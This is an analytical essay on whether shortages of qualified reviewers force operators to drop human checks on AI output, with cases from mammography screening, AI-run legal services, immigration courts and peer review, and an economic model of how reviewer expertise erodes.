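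Dembrower and colleagues mention three drawbacks of using two radiologists with AI: the cost, the worry caused by more recalls, and the failure to address the shortage of radiologists. Ending the shortage would remove only the third drawback, so the second radiologist would probably not return automatically, even though the shortage may well have been the decisive reason for removing them.

### AI alone

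The next step would be to remove the human check entirely for some women, by letting software clear mammograms that no radiologist has seen. In ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone would have cleared 52,419 of the 55,581 mammograms, and radiologists would have discussed only the other 3,162.

AI alone found 15 fewer cancers than one radiologist plus AI, and recalled 680 fewer women without cancer. It would also save 55,581 more readings. Nicholls reports that attention at Sankt Göran is now shifting to using AI alone. The hospital's radiologists no longer work evenings to keep up, so if it made this change, it would be under much less pressure from a shortage than when it replaced the second reader.

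A more cautious version would leave only low-risk mammograms to AI alone. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, calculated what would have happened if radiologists had not read the 56.7% of mammograms that the software marked as normal. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the group screened without AI, and recalls 15% lower. When radiologists read every mammogram, detection was about 18% higher than in that group, based on the rates in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Radiologists therefore found very few additional cancers in the mammograms marked as normal.

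The radiologists also spent little time on these mammograms, with a median of 16 seconds for those marked as normal and 30 seconds for those the software had left unclassified. They may have been relying on the software's opinion, which would dilute the human check, or these mammograms may have been easier to read. The researchers could not distinguish between the two explanations because they could not measure reading times in the group without AI.

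The number of false positives depends heavily on who deals with the cases the software flags. In Stockholm, two radiologists discussed each flagged case and dismissed nearly three quarters. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* modelled AI alone and found that it missed the fewest cancers but produced many more false positives and cost more than double reading did. One radiologist assisted by AI was the better value.

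Accuracy figures cannot settle every objection. Dembrower and colleagues ask who would be medically responsible for a mammogram that no doctor had seen, whether the public would accept it, and how radiologists would train. They also say that AI should not read alone unless earlier mammograms and current symptoms are also taken into account. There is no standard procedure yet for detecting drift in the software's performance, for example after a hospital buys new X-ray machines. A radiologist reading every mammogram would probably notice a sudden change.

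So far, permission to replace both readers has been harder to get than permission to replace only the second. The Stockholm and Copenhagen programmes and the MASAI trial all had a radiologist read every mammogram. Gommers told ecancer that the MASAI results do not support replacing radiologists, because at least one still has to read the images. According to RSNA, Danish national guidelines prohibited full replacement at the time of the southern Danish study. If Denmark lifted that rule for low-risk mammograms, radiologists in the Capital Region could stop reading 70% of mammograms, which would cut their remaining readings by more than half.

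## Lawyers as reviewers: licences, sampling and lowered requirements

Lawyers, like radiologists, need years of study and a licence, but there are far more of them. England and Wales have over 200,000 solicitors, according to City AM's *Watchdog takes aim at lawyers blaming juniors for AI blunders*. That is more than 300 per 100,000 people, compared with about 10 radiologists per 100,000 in the UK. The American Bar Association counts about 1.3 million active lawyers in the United States, more than the number of practising physicians.

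### A large profession with unstaffed work

The United States has almost four lawyers per 1,000 residents, but the American Bar Association's 2020 profile of the profession found that about 40% of counties had fewer than one per 1,000. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid for people on low incomes, reported in 2022 that these people got too little legal help or none for 92% of their serious civil legal problems. Many had not looked for a lawyer, so the figure overstates how many cases are waiting for one.

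If a legal aid office doubled its salaries, it could probably fill its posts within months with lawyers who already have a licence, so its shortage is pay-limited. Higher pay would work more slowly in rural counties, because lawyers would have to move there.

The supply of qualified reviewers also depends on how much work the law reserves for lawyers. In 2025 the English High Court ruled that staff without authorisation could help a solicitor with litigation but could not conduct it, even under supervision. Lankester writes in the Law Gazette that publicly funded services with few staff rely heavily on such caseworkers. For a law centre with two solicitors and eight caseworkers, the ruling cut the number of people who could run a case from ten to two. The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026), so the eight caseworkers could run cases again, although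 no new lawyers had been trained.

### Machine ranking in document review

In a lawsuit, each side usually has to hand over its relevant documents. Lawyers used to find them by reading everything or searching for keywords. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a discrimination case with about three million documents, New York judge Andrew Peck approved the use of software to rank them instead.

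The defendant's lawyers would first read a random sample of 2,399 documents and mark the relevant ones. The software would learn from their choices and rank the rest, and the lawyers would correct it over several rounds. They would then read the highest-ranked documents before handing them over. Finally, they would read another 2,399 documents from those the software had rejected.

The sample size comes from a standard formula. To estimate a share to within 2 percentage points, 95% of the time, takes at most

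1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.02² = 2,401 documents

and very slightly fewer when the pile is finite. Suppose the lawyers find 5 relevant documents in the final sample. That is only 0.2%, but in a rejected pile of 2.9 million it implies about 6,000 relevant documents that nobody will read.

Peck's reasons included the volume of documents, the cost, the agreement of both sides to use such software, and the software's superiority to the alternatives, but not a lack of lawyers. At 50 documents an hour, reading three million would have taken 60,000 hours, or a year's work for 33 lawyers, and a large New York firm could have hired that many. At the defendant's estimate of $5 a document, the review would have cost $15 million. An English court gave similar reasons in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property* (2016) and put the cost of a full manual search at several million pounds or more.

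Evidence on accuracy made the decision easier. Grossman and Cormack (2011) found that, across five search tasks, software-assisted review caught 77% of the relevant documents on average, while manual review caught 59%. A court that insisted on manual review would therefore have kept a check that missed about two fifths of the relevant documents. Grossman and Cormack chose two of the best software-assisted teams, however, so a typical firm may have gained less from the software.

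### Garfield AI

Garfield AI is an English law firm whose software prepares claims for unpaid debts of up to £10,000. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised it in 2025. A client uploads an invoice, and the software checks whether the claim is within the legal time limit, drafts a reminder and a formal demand, and can prepare the later documents, up to those for trial.

The conditions the SRA announced do not require a solicitor to read every document. The client must approve each step, the software may not propose case law, and named solicitors are responsible for everything it produces. The SRA also mentioned closer oversight of claims during the launch.

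At first the founder, solicitor Philip Young, went further than that. He told the Law Gazette that he was personally checking all the output. The Gazette noted that this would not be viable if the service became popular. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, he planned to move to a "risk-based sampling approach" once he was confident in the results.

Low prices, rather than a lack of solicitors, explain that plan. Clients had started just over 600 claims by June 2026, about 11 a week, according to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. If each claim produced six documents and each took ten minutes to read, one solicitor could check them all in 11 hours a week. Garfield had four solicitors at its launch. A formal demand costs the client £7.50, and the documents that start a claim cost £50, according to Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm*.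 At an illustrative £150 an hour, a ten-minute check would cost £25, more than three times the price of the demand.

In June 2026 Garfield reported its first win at trial, for a freelance consultant whose client owed her £7,000. *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first* (Robbie, 2026) reports that no lawyer oversaw the work before the trial. If so, Garfield had by then stopped checking every document in at least some cases. The consultant still had to approve each one, but she was not a lawyer, so this was an extreme form of dilution.

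### The lawyer who answers for the work

Anyone who conducts litigation in England without authorisation commits a crime, which seems to rule out removing human checks entirely. But the Court of Appeal held that the person who conducts litigation is the one who directs it and takes responsibility for it. A solicitor may delegate the tasks, and for routine work it may be enough to hold regular meetings and sample what the staff produce.

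The SRA rewrote its guidance after the judgment. *Effective supervision* allows supervisors to review a small sample of standardised, low-risk work, provided the sample includes work that staff did not ask them to look at. Work produced with AI needs "appropriate human review", but the guidance gives no minimum.

The guidance is stricter about risky work, and an earlier version dealt directly with shortages. It gave the example of a legal aid firm with so many files that its supervisors check only a small sample, although mistakes could seriously harm clients. The SRA would not accept this and told such firms to "resource" their supervision accordingly, so a shortage of supervisors did not excuse checking less.

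The rules leave some room for a service with no lawyer. In the Mazur case, the parties broadly agreed that advice, letters to the other side, gathering evidence and other work before a claim probably do not count as conducting litigation. A software company could sell all of that without employing a solicitor. People may also conduct their own cases, but they may not hand them over to an unauthorised person. Whether they may hand them over to software is less clear. Datoo, a member of the Law Society's council, points out that the legislation does not specify when an AI system stops being a lawyer's tool and starts to run the case.

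Datoo also warns that a responsible lawyer may end up like a fuse, absorbing failures in work they don't direct. A lawyer who signs hundreds of documents a day could be in that position. The SRA holds solicitors accountable for AI output however they produced it, which gives them a strong reason to check it, but some still do not check well enough. Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm* describes a 2026 case in which the large firm Pinsent Masons misled the High Court after relying on AI search results, then reported itself to the SRA.

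### Temporary immigration judges

American immigration courts have dealt with a shortage of judges without automating anything. The judges decide whether the government may deport someone. The Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), the part of the Department of Justice that runs the courts, had a backlog of about 4.1 million cases in January 2025.

The Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR) can appoint temporary judges, but until August 2025 they had to be current or former judges of certain kinds, or Justice Department lawyers with ten years' experience of immigration law. EOIR's *Designation of Temporary Immigration Judges* (2025) reports that it had used fewer than a dozen temporary judges in ten years, and that only a handful of its retired judges were willing to return. The August 2025 rule lets it appoint any attorney for renewable terms of up to six months. The government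 authorised about 600 military and civilian lawyers from the Defense Department to serve, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Relaxes Rules on Who Can Serve as Temporary Immigration Judges*.

This is dilution, because a judge still hears every case but may know much less about immigration law. EOIR replies that its regulations never required permanent judges to have experience in immigration law either, and that some people without it have become exemplary judges. It gives no figures on how often judges without that experience make mistakes.

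The country has 1.3 million licensed lawyers, so their number was never the limit. The regulations require only that a permanent judge be an attorney and leave further criteria to internal policy, but the department's own rule had kept most lawyers out of temporary posts. The department's treatment of existing judges also worsened the shortage. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) counts 279 judges who resigned or were fired by the department in fiscal 2025 and 2026, out of 735 at the end of fiscal 2024. At the earlier rate of 5% a year, about 74 would have left, and the courts would have kept some 205 more experienced judges. They gained far fewer temporary judges than that. TRAC counts 53 who joined in fiscal 2026, while notices from EOIR and the Department of Justice announce at least 77.

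Short terms also limit what newcomers can contribute. The Department of Justice's *EOIR Announces 77 Immigration Judges and 5 Temporary Immigration Judges* (2026) reports that the courts completed 1.08 million cases between January 2025 and May 2026. That is roughly 1,150 a year for each of about 700 judges. If a temporary judge takes three months to learn the job and uses half of an experienced judge's time during those months, the courts break even after four and a half months, which leaves a month and a half of net gain in a six-month term. For 77 judges, that gain is about 11,000 cases, or 0.3% of the 3.53 million still pending in May. A second term would add about 44,000.

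The backlog has nevertheless fallen. Permanent hiring probably contributed more than the temporary judges did, since the department appointed a record 153 permanent judges in the fiscal year to May.

It is harder to tell whether less experienced judges decide differently. Judges denied 94% of asylum cases in June 2026, but TRAC found that three quarters of 130 judges who had served since 2021 were denying a larger share than before, an increase that new judges cannot explain. In Massachusetts, the civil liberties group ACLU has sued for records on the military lawyers. Betancourt (2026) reports in *ACLU of Mass. sues feds over records on military personnel* that at least three appear to have served in the state's immigration courts.

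### Which mistakes each response catches

Sampling is good at finding faults that recur. Suppose a firm sends 1,000 letters a month and a solicitor reads 50 at random. If an outdated template has caused errors in 20% of the letters, the solicitor is almost certain to see one of them (1 − 0.8⁵⁰ is over 99.99%) and can correct the template. If instead 1% of the letters contain unrelated mistakes, the sample has only a 39% chance of including any, and on average 95% of the faulty letters go out unread.

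Making a named lawyer responsible gives that lawyer a reason to look for mistakes and gives the client someone to hold liable, who must carry insurance, but it doesn't guarantee that mistakes are caught. Lower requirements keep a person on every case who may notice unusual facts, but a judge who doesn't know the relevant rule may not see why those facts matter.

Sampling therefore suits repetitive work in which a single mistake does little harm. A wrongful deportation is serious and hard to reverse, and the SRA's guidance lists deportation among the risks that supervisors should consider when deciding how closely to check.

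### An unchecked service or none

Young argues that the consultant's case would not have existed without Garfield, because she could not afford lawyers. On this view, the fair comparison is between unchecked software and no help at all. The argument is strong when debts are small. Suppose 100 people are each owed £1,000 and none would hire a lawyer. If 60 of them recover the money with unchecked software and 65 would with a solicitor's check, the check brings in another £5,000. At £150 a claim it costs £15,000, so the clients as a group are better off without it. The check recovers more than it costs only if the average debt is above £3,000. At the consultant's £7,000, it would bring in £35,000, well over its cost.

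The main objection is that the five who lose may never learn why. Clients can tell whether Garfield has the right invoice and dates, because they supplied them. They usually cannot tell whether it has overlooked a legal argument, and someone who loses for that reason may think the claim was weak. Having clients approve each step therefore catches factual errors but few legal ones. Consumers seem to be aware of the problem, since only 4% of those in a survey cited by Law360 would trust AI legal services on their own.

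The consultant's win does not settle the matter, because a barrister argued her case and the other side's lawyers and a judge saw the documents. Many debt claims are never argued before a judge because the debtor pays or fails to respond, so a lawyer may never read them. Debtors also do not choose the software, although Young says they benefit from properly presented claims.

An independent solicitor could estimate the number of hidden mistakes by rereading a random 100 of the 600 claims started. At an hour each, this would cost £15,000. Averaged over all 600 claims, that is £25 per claim, half of what Garfield charges to draft one.

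## Does a shortage force operators to remove the check?

Garfield AI had enough solicitors to read every document, but its prices were too low to pay for their time. An operator could also have the opposite problem, with money for reviewers and nobody to hire. If it then let decisions take effect unchecked because it had no workable alternative, that would be a forced removal. The argument that shortages lead to this has five premises:

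1. The work needs more qualified reviewers than the operator has.
2. No pay the operator could feasibly offer would supply them in time.
3. The operator cannot delay, reduce or decline the work.
4. Less qualified people or shorter reviews would not do.
5. The law, and the operator's liability for mistakes, allow it to remove the check.

If all five conditions are true, the operator has decisions to make and nobody suitable to review them, so it has to remove the check. Otherwise, it still has a choice. For example, SSA could let applicants wait, the immigration courts could appoint less experienced lawyers, and Meta and TikTok already employed the moderators they replaced.

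At most, a shortage forces an operator to leave unchecked the decisions that its existing reviewers cannot get to. An operator with 20 of the 34 reviewers it needs can still check 1,200 of its 2,000 decisions a day. The shortage might explain why the other 800 go unchecked, but it cannot explain why the operator would dismiss the 20 reviewers it has.

### How many reviewers are enough

Operators often set the standard that leaves them short of reviewers. The operator with 20 reviewers would have enough if it checked 12% of its decisions instead of 20%. U.S. Bank similarly capped the number of its alerts to match its staff.

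Lowering the standard still leads to the predicted outcome, because 800 more decisions a day go unchecked. But those checks may not have been worth making. Suppose each corrected mistake saves someone $400 and each check costs $5. If the 800 least risky decisions contain one mistake in 200, checking them saves at most $2 per decision, so dropping those checks makes sense with or without a shortage.

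The need for human review sometimes grows for reasons outside the operator's control. Scientists post their papers on arXiv, a free online server, usually before a journal has reviewed them, and volunteer moderators screen the submissions. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets, or about one for every four or five papers. AI tools explain some of the growth. Naito cites a study of more than two million preprints that found that authors who adopted language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background. With so many more submissions, arXiv could not keep up its old standard without more of the moderators' time.

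### No shortage at a high enough wage

The Cato Institute's objection to the premise about pay is that an operator that cannot find reviewers has not offered enough. This is usually true of a single operator, but it is less helpful when everyone needs the same people. Suppose a country's 100 specialists each work 40 hours a week, or 4,000 hours in total, while hospitals and insurers together want 5,000. As pay rises, the specialists may work slightly longer, and the buyers least willing to pay drop out until the rest can get all the hours they want. At the new price there is no shortage in the economic sense, but the buyers who dropped out still have no specialist, and any insurers among them must decline the work, weaken the check or remove it.

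Both sides can therefore be right about the same market. They disagree about what counts as feasible pay. An operator that could fill its posts at $500 an hour, but stops at $150 because the check is not worth more to it, has made a decision about cost. Higher pay fails to relieve a shortage only while the number of available people is nearly fixed. That period lasted a few months for the moderators sent home in 2020, and would last about a year for disability examiners and over a decade for radiologists.

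### Peer review, where most reviewers work for nothing

Scientific journals ask other scientists to judge a paper before publishing it. Most of these reviewers are unpaid, so pay can do little to match supply with demand. *The present and future of peer review* reports that editors had to send 1.9 invitations to secure one reviewer in 2013 and 2.4 in 2018. It attributes the increase to the lack of an incentive and the falling number of qualified reviewers per paper.

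The obvious remedy for a shortage of reviewers is to pay them. *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion*, by Cotton, Alam and colleagues, describes a trial at the journal *Critical Care Medicine*, which offered reviewers $250 in alternating two-week periods. With the offer, 49.8% of invitations led to a completed review, compared with 42.2% without it. Reviews also arrived about a day sooner with the offer, and their quality was the same.

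Paying reviewers is an expensive way to get more reviews. For every 1,000 invitations, the journal would receive 498 reviews instead of 422 and pay for all 498, so the 76 additional reviews would cost about $1,600 each. It could get as many additional reviews by sending another 180 unpaid invitations, but scientists would then have more requests to handle. *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, a conference abstract on the trial by the same researchers, estimates that paying for every review would cost the journal nearly $150,000 a year.

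Another scheme paid a similar sum and had much better results. According to Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days*, the journal *Biology Open* contracted a pool of reviewers and paid them £220 per paper if the review was good and on time. The reviewers accepted 67% of invitations, compared with 23% under the usual system, and the average time to a first decision fell from 37.7 working days to 5.5. The comparison somewhat overstates the scheme's effect, because people in the pool had already agreed to review and the journal used them only for papers that matched their expertise, but the difference is too large to dismiss. *When peer review drags on* says that payment has only marginally reduced turnaround times, which is consistent with the $250 trial but not with this one.

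Neither result shows what would happen if every journal paid. *The challenge of reviewers scarcity in academic journals* describes a survey in which available time was the most important factor when scientists declined to review, although most respondents favoured some reward. A single journal can get a larger share of that time by paying reviewers. If all journals paid, scientists might review somewhat more, but they would have to give up research, teaching or leisure to do it. Pay therefore largely determines whether a single journal is short of reviewers, but a shortage across all journals also depends on how many scientists there are and how many papers they write.

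Journals and conferences have begun to test AI as a possible substitute for human reviewers. The AAAI conference, a large annual meeting on artificial intelligence, obtained an AI review of each of its 22,977 main submissions for 2026 and kept its human reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey in which respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. Most reviewers said the AI review had not changed their evaluation of the paper.

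In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) split the human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into 2,960 separate criticisms. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. On a measure combining all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, while the best-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. Two other models scored about the same as the best-rated human reviewers.

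The AI reviewers were instructed to make at most five criticisms, which gave them one advantage in this comparison. A typical AI review contained four criticisms, and a typical human review contained seven. If the combined score is roughly the share of criticisms that are good, GPT-5.2 would make 2.4 good criticisms per paper, and a human who matched the best reviewers' rate would make 3.4 in a review of typical length.

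The researchers conclude that AI should complement human reviewers without replacing them. Their results on variety support this better than their results on accuracy, which are weak evidence because newer models have already superseded the ones they tested. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human had raised. But two AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their points, compared with 3% for two humans, so a journal that replaced three people with three models would get much less than three independent opinions.

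AI could also help a limited number of reviewers handle more papers. The scientists needed about ten minutes to judge each criticism, so checking a typical AI review would take about 40 minutes, probably less than reviewing the paper from scratch. But the human check that journals are trying to preserve is not very consistent. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, another AI conference, in which separate committees judged the same papers. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

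### Delay, lost business and queues

When arXiv's moderators could not keep up, arXiv reduced their work by limiting each person to two submissions a month, starting on 1 October 2026. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. arXiv also discourages careless submissions. According to CERN Courier (2026), authors risk a year's suspension if a paper contains unchecked language-model output, such as references to nonexistent papers.

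The cap has not reduced total submissions so far. According to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), arXiv received about 42,000 papers in October, 4% more than in September. Submissions had been doubling every two years, or about 3% growth a month, so there is no sign of a slowdown yet. A cap of two papers does not affect the many authors who submit only one.

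An operator short of reviewers can keep the check by accepting less work, as arXiv does. Avasthi (2026) objects in a blog post that the time of arXiv's volunteer moderators, rather than the amount of science people do, now determines how much enters the scientific record. The resulting delay does harm prolific scientists.

A company with competitors may find this much harder. Suppose two firms check job applicants' backgrounds for employers. Software compiles each report, and a reviewer looks for mistakes, such as a conviction that belongs to someone with the same name. Both firms have only 60% of the reviewers they need, and new ones take a year to train. The first firm keeps the check and delivers its reports late, while the second drops it and delivers within the hour. If the first firm loses 5% of its clients each month, it has 54% of its original work after a year. Its existing reviewers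 can then check every report, so it no longer needs the trainees.

The pressure to remove the check is strongest when clients notice delays but not mistakes. In the example, the missing check harms the applicant who loses a job because of a false record, and the employer may never learn of the mistake. If clients could compare error rates, the slower firm might gain business. A law requiring every firm to check its reports would also reduce the pressure, because no firm could then win clients by skipping the check. California's rule on refusals of care has this effect among insurers.

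It is unclear how often competition leads operators to remove checks. MIT Sloan writes that AI systems now produce more computer code than any individual can realistically audit, and that the code often ships anyway. It does not separate the effect of competition from the effect of a reviewer shortage.

A public agency usually has no competitor. With the same 60% capacity, an agency that receives 1,000 applications a week can decide 600, so after a year it has a backlog of 20,800. Someone who applies then will wait about 35 weeks, but cannot take the application elsewhere. American disability applicants were in this position as their average wait grew. The agency faces mainly complaints, lawsuits and pressure from politicians over the delay, so it can keep the check for years after a company would have lost its clients. A legal deadline would prevent either an agency or a company from keeping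 the check by letting the backlog grow.

### When a worse check is no check

Almost any operator could keep some sort of check by using less qualified people or giving reviewers less time. Cigna's doctors, for example, kept signing refusals at 1.2 seconds each. This is a strong objection to the claim that a shortage forces operators to remove the check.

Whether reviewers should spend less time on each file to cover more of them depends on how quickly their accuracy falls. Suppose 2,000 decisions contain 100 mistakes, spread evenly, and a reviewer with 6 minutes per file catches 80% of them. If twenty reviewers have time to give 1,200 files the full 6 minutes, they will catch 48 mistakes. They could instead give all 2,000 files 3.6 minutes each, but this is better only if they catch more than 48% of the mistakes at that speed. If reading a file takes 4 minutes, they will catch very few, and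 the operator would catch more by leaving 800 decisions unchecked and giving the rest the full 6 minutes.

Less experienced reviewers may also approve AI-generated material too readily. Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, warn that when expert reviewers resign, organisations may replace them with junior colleagues who trust this material more and sign it off quickly. Experience does not fully solve the problem. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots had error rates of around 55% when an automated system failed, even though they had the information they needed in front of them.

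An operator could test a diluted check by secretly adding known mistakes to the review queue. If reviewers catch almost none of them, the operator has already removed the check in practice, even though it still pays reviewers to sign off.

### What the law and liability allow

The effect of a shortage can depend on the rules. The Solicitors Regulation Authority told overstretched legal aid firms to pay for proper supervision, while SSA's instructions let disability offices approve some claims without a physician. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. According to the World Economic Forum, regulators do not accept a token human review as a way around this restriction.

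Even where the law lets operators remove a check, liability may discourage them from doing so. Suppose checking each decision costs $5 and catches one mistake in every 100 decisions. The operator spends $500 per mistake caught, so the check saves money only if each mistake would otherwise cost the operator more than that. If a mistake does $2,000 of harm but only one victim in ten claims compensation, the operator pays $200 per mistake on average and saves money by dropping the check. If one in four claimed, the operator would break even.

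Heavier liability also weakens the premise that the operator cannot decline the work. If every victim claimed, an unchecked decision would cost the operator $20 on average. An operator that earned $3 per decision would decline the work rather than decide without a check. It would have to make unchecked decisions only if it were obliged to decide, as a public agency often is.

YouTube in March 2020 comes closest to meeting all five premises, but it still had people handling appeals, and it could have delayed the uncertain videos.

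### Shortages that operators create

The five premises describe an operator's position on the day it removes the check. An operator that stopped training reviewers years earlier may have nobody to hire that day, but it helped cause the shortage.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that automation makes this likely across the economy. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and data accumulate. The cost of checking the result falls much more slowly, if at all, because it depends on human experience:

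cost of a check = wage × feedback time ÷ experience

Feedback time is how long a mistake takes to become apparent, which may be a fraction of a second for a programming error and years for a bad investment. Experienced reviewers can recognise a mistake before it does any damage, so their experience lowers the cost of checking. A firm automates a task when software is cheaper than a person, and if checking the result costs more than the firm is willing to spend, it uses the software unchecked.

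Experience comes from doing the work, and it fades:

change in experience per year = routine work + simulated practice − d × experience

where d is the share of experience that disappears each year. If routine work and practice stay constant, experience settles at their sum divided by d.

Suppose d is 0.1, people spend 0.8 of their time on routine work, and there is no simulated practice. Experience then stays at 8. If automation halves the routine work, experience gradually falls towards 4 and the cost of a check gradually doubles. After five years, experience is still 6.4 and a check costs about 25% more. A firm willing to pay up to 30% more than the original cost would stop checking after about six years, because of its earlier decision to automate.

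Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop, because software takes over the routine work that used to train juniors to become expert reviewers. In a second mechanism, which they call the codifier's curse, experts' corrections to a system's output become training data that makes their own work easier to automate. Refusing to help achieves little, because another expert will accept the money. Meta's moderators supplied such data each time they labelled a violation.

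Firms might respond by having one AI system check another. The model predicts that this will create false confidence, since similar systems tend to miss the same things. The peer review study offers some support for this, although the overlap it found between AI reviewers was in the problems they identified, not the ones they missed.

These results are theoretical. The model assumes that people do less routine work as automation spreads, and nobody has estimated how fast reviewers' experience fades or what a check costs in the model's terms. The main result also depends on holding wages constant. In one extension, pay rises faster than experience, so the most experienced reviewers cost the most per check. Losing them would then make checks cheaper, the opposite of what the main model predicts.

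Measurements of junior hiring are only beginning to appear. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated where AI mostly replaced work, while employment held steady or grew where AI mostly assisted people. This supports the first step of the argument, but the study did not examine whether these occupations later ran short of reviewers.

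Any such shortage would develop slowly. If 16% fewer people entered an occupation each year and careers lasted 40 years, the workforce would be only 2% smaller after five years. Having fewer juniors therefore cannot explain much of today's difficulty in finding experienced reviewers. It could matter a great deal in the 2030s, unless software needs far less checking by then.

There is even less evidence that reviewers are losing skill. The World Economic Forum article argues that a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts will gradually lose the judgement that comes from drafting them. This is plausible, but the article doesn't measure any such loss. Its simulator studies show that people rely too much on automation, which can happen even with their skills intact. Catalini and colleagues mention research on robotic surgery, where trainee surgeons had less chance to practise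 and had to find unofficial ways to learn. The World Economic Forum article recommends that reviewers regularly work without AI, as pilots practise flying without autopilot. Their results in those sessions would also show whether their skills were declining.

Tate and Yang describe reviewers' current experience, based on an industry panel they held in 2026 and conversations with organisations. Staff with little expertise use AI to produce a 50-page report in under half an hour, and an expert then spends hours correcting it. The experts burn out and often leave, while their junior colleagues lose their jobs or never get hired. One senior manager wanted to cut an engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. Tate and Yang do not say how many people they spoke to or give any turnover rates, so their account shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

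They also estimate that the reviewer's share of the work has risen from about 20% to more than 80%. That share can rise without reviewers working any harder. Suppose a report used to take 32 hours to write and 8 to review. If AI cuts the writing to 2 hours, reviewing becomes 80% of the work even though it still takes 8 hours. Reviewers become overloaded because the writer can now produce 16 reports in the time one used to take, and reviewing them would take 128 hours. The organisation could prevent this by limiting how many reports people send for review, much as arXiv limits papers.

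Not every operator is responsible for its own shortage. A small insurer may always have relied on hiring examiners trained by larger ones, and it can do little if they all stop training at once. An insurer that trains people may lose them to competitors that do not. A regulator asked to excuse a missing check could still look at the operator's past decisions. SSA's rules call for information on what an office has done to recruit consultants in the previous 18 months. A similar rule could call for the number of trainees an operator took on early enough for them to have qualified.

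### Two operators with the same review costs

Suppose two insurers each need 34 claims examiners and have 20. They use the same software under the same law, and each review costs them $5. The first can hire 14 experienced examiners next week, because another insurer in its city has just closed. The second can't find qualified applicants at any salary, and training new examiners takes a year.

If a check saves each insurer $8 in appeals and compensation, the first insurer hires the 14 people and continues to check everything. While the second trains 14 people, it uses overtime, delays less urgent claims and checks the riskiest ones first. If that is not enough, it lets some claims through unchecked until the trainees are ready. If a check saves only $3, both insurers drop it, and the second insurer's lack of applicants does not affect its decision.

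The two insurers pay the same for the reviews they already do, but the second cannot buy another at any price this year. An economist might say that its next review is therefore infinitely expensive, so the insurers' costs are not equal and scarcity is just an extreme kind of cost. The distinction between scarcity and cost still matters in practice, because the second insurer needs qualified people and a subsidy would not provide them this year.

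An observer who knows only that the second insurer has stopped checking some claims cannot tell why. Other facts would help:

| What to measure | If a shortage caused the removal | If cost caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment beforehand | Rising pay offers, few qualified applicants | No vacancies, or qualified applicants turned away |
| Existing reviewers | They stay and are fully occupied | Some lose their jobs or move to other work |
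| Trainees | As many as the staff can teach | Few or none |
| Claims that lose the check | Only those beyond the reviewers' capacity | All those where a check costs more than it saves |
| When qualified people become available | The check returns | The check stays away |

A regulator could also test directly whether an operator has a real shortage by offering it money for the missing reviews and, separately, a list of qualified people willing to work at the current salary. An operator that removed the check to save money would accept the money and have no use for the list, while one with a real shortage could do little with the money but would hire from the list at once.

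The last row of the table is the least reliable, because the software may improve while the operator waits. The Stockholm hospital, for example, would probably not bring back its second radiologist even if it could. Later software improvements do not affect job advertisements, pay offers and applications from before the operator removed the check, and most operators already keep these records.
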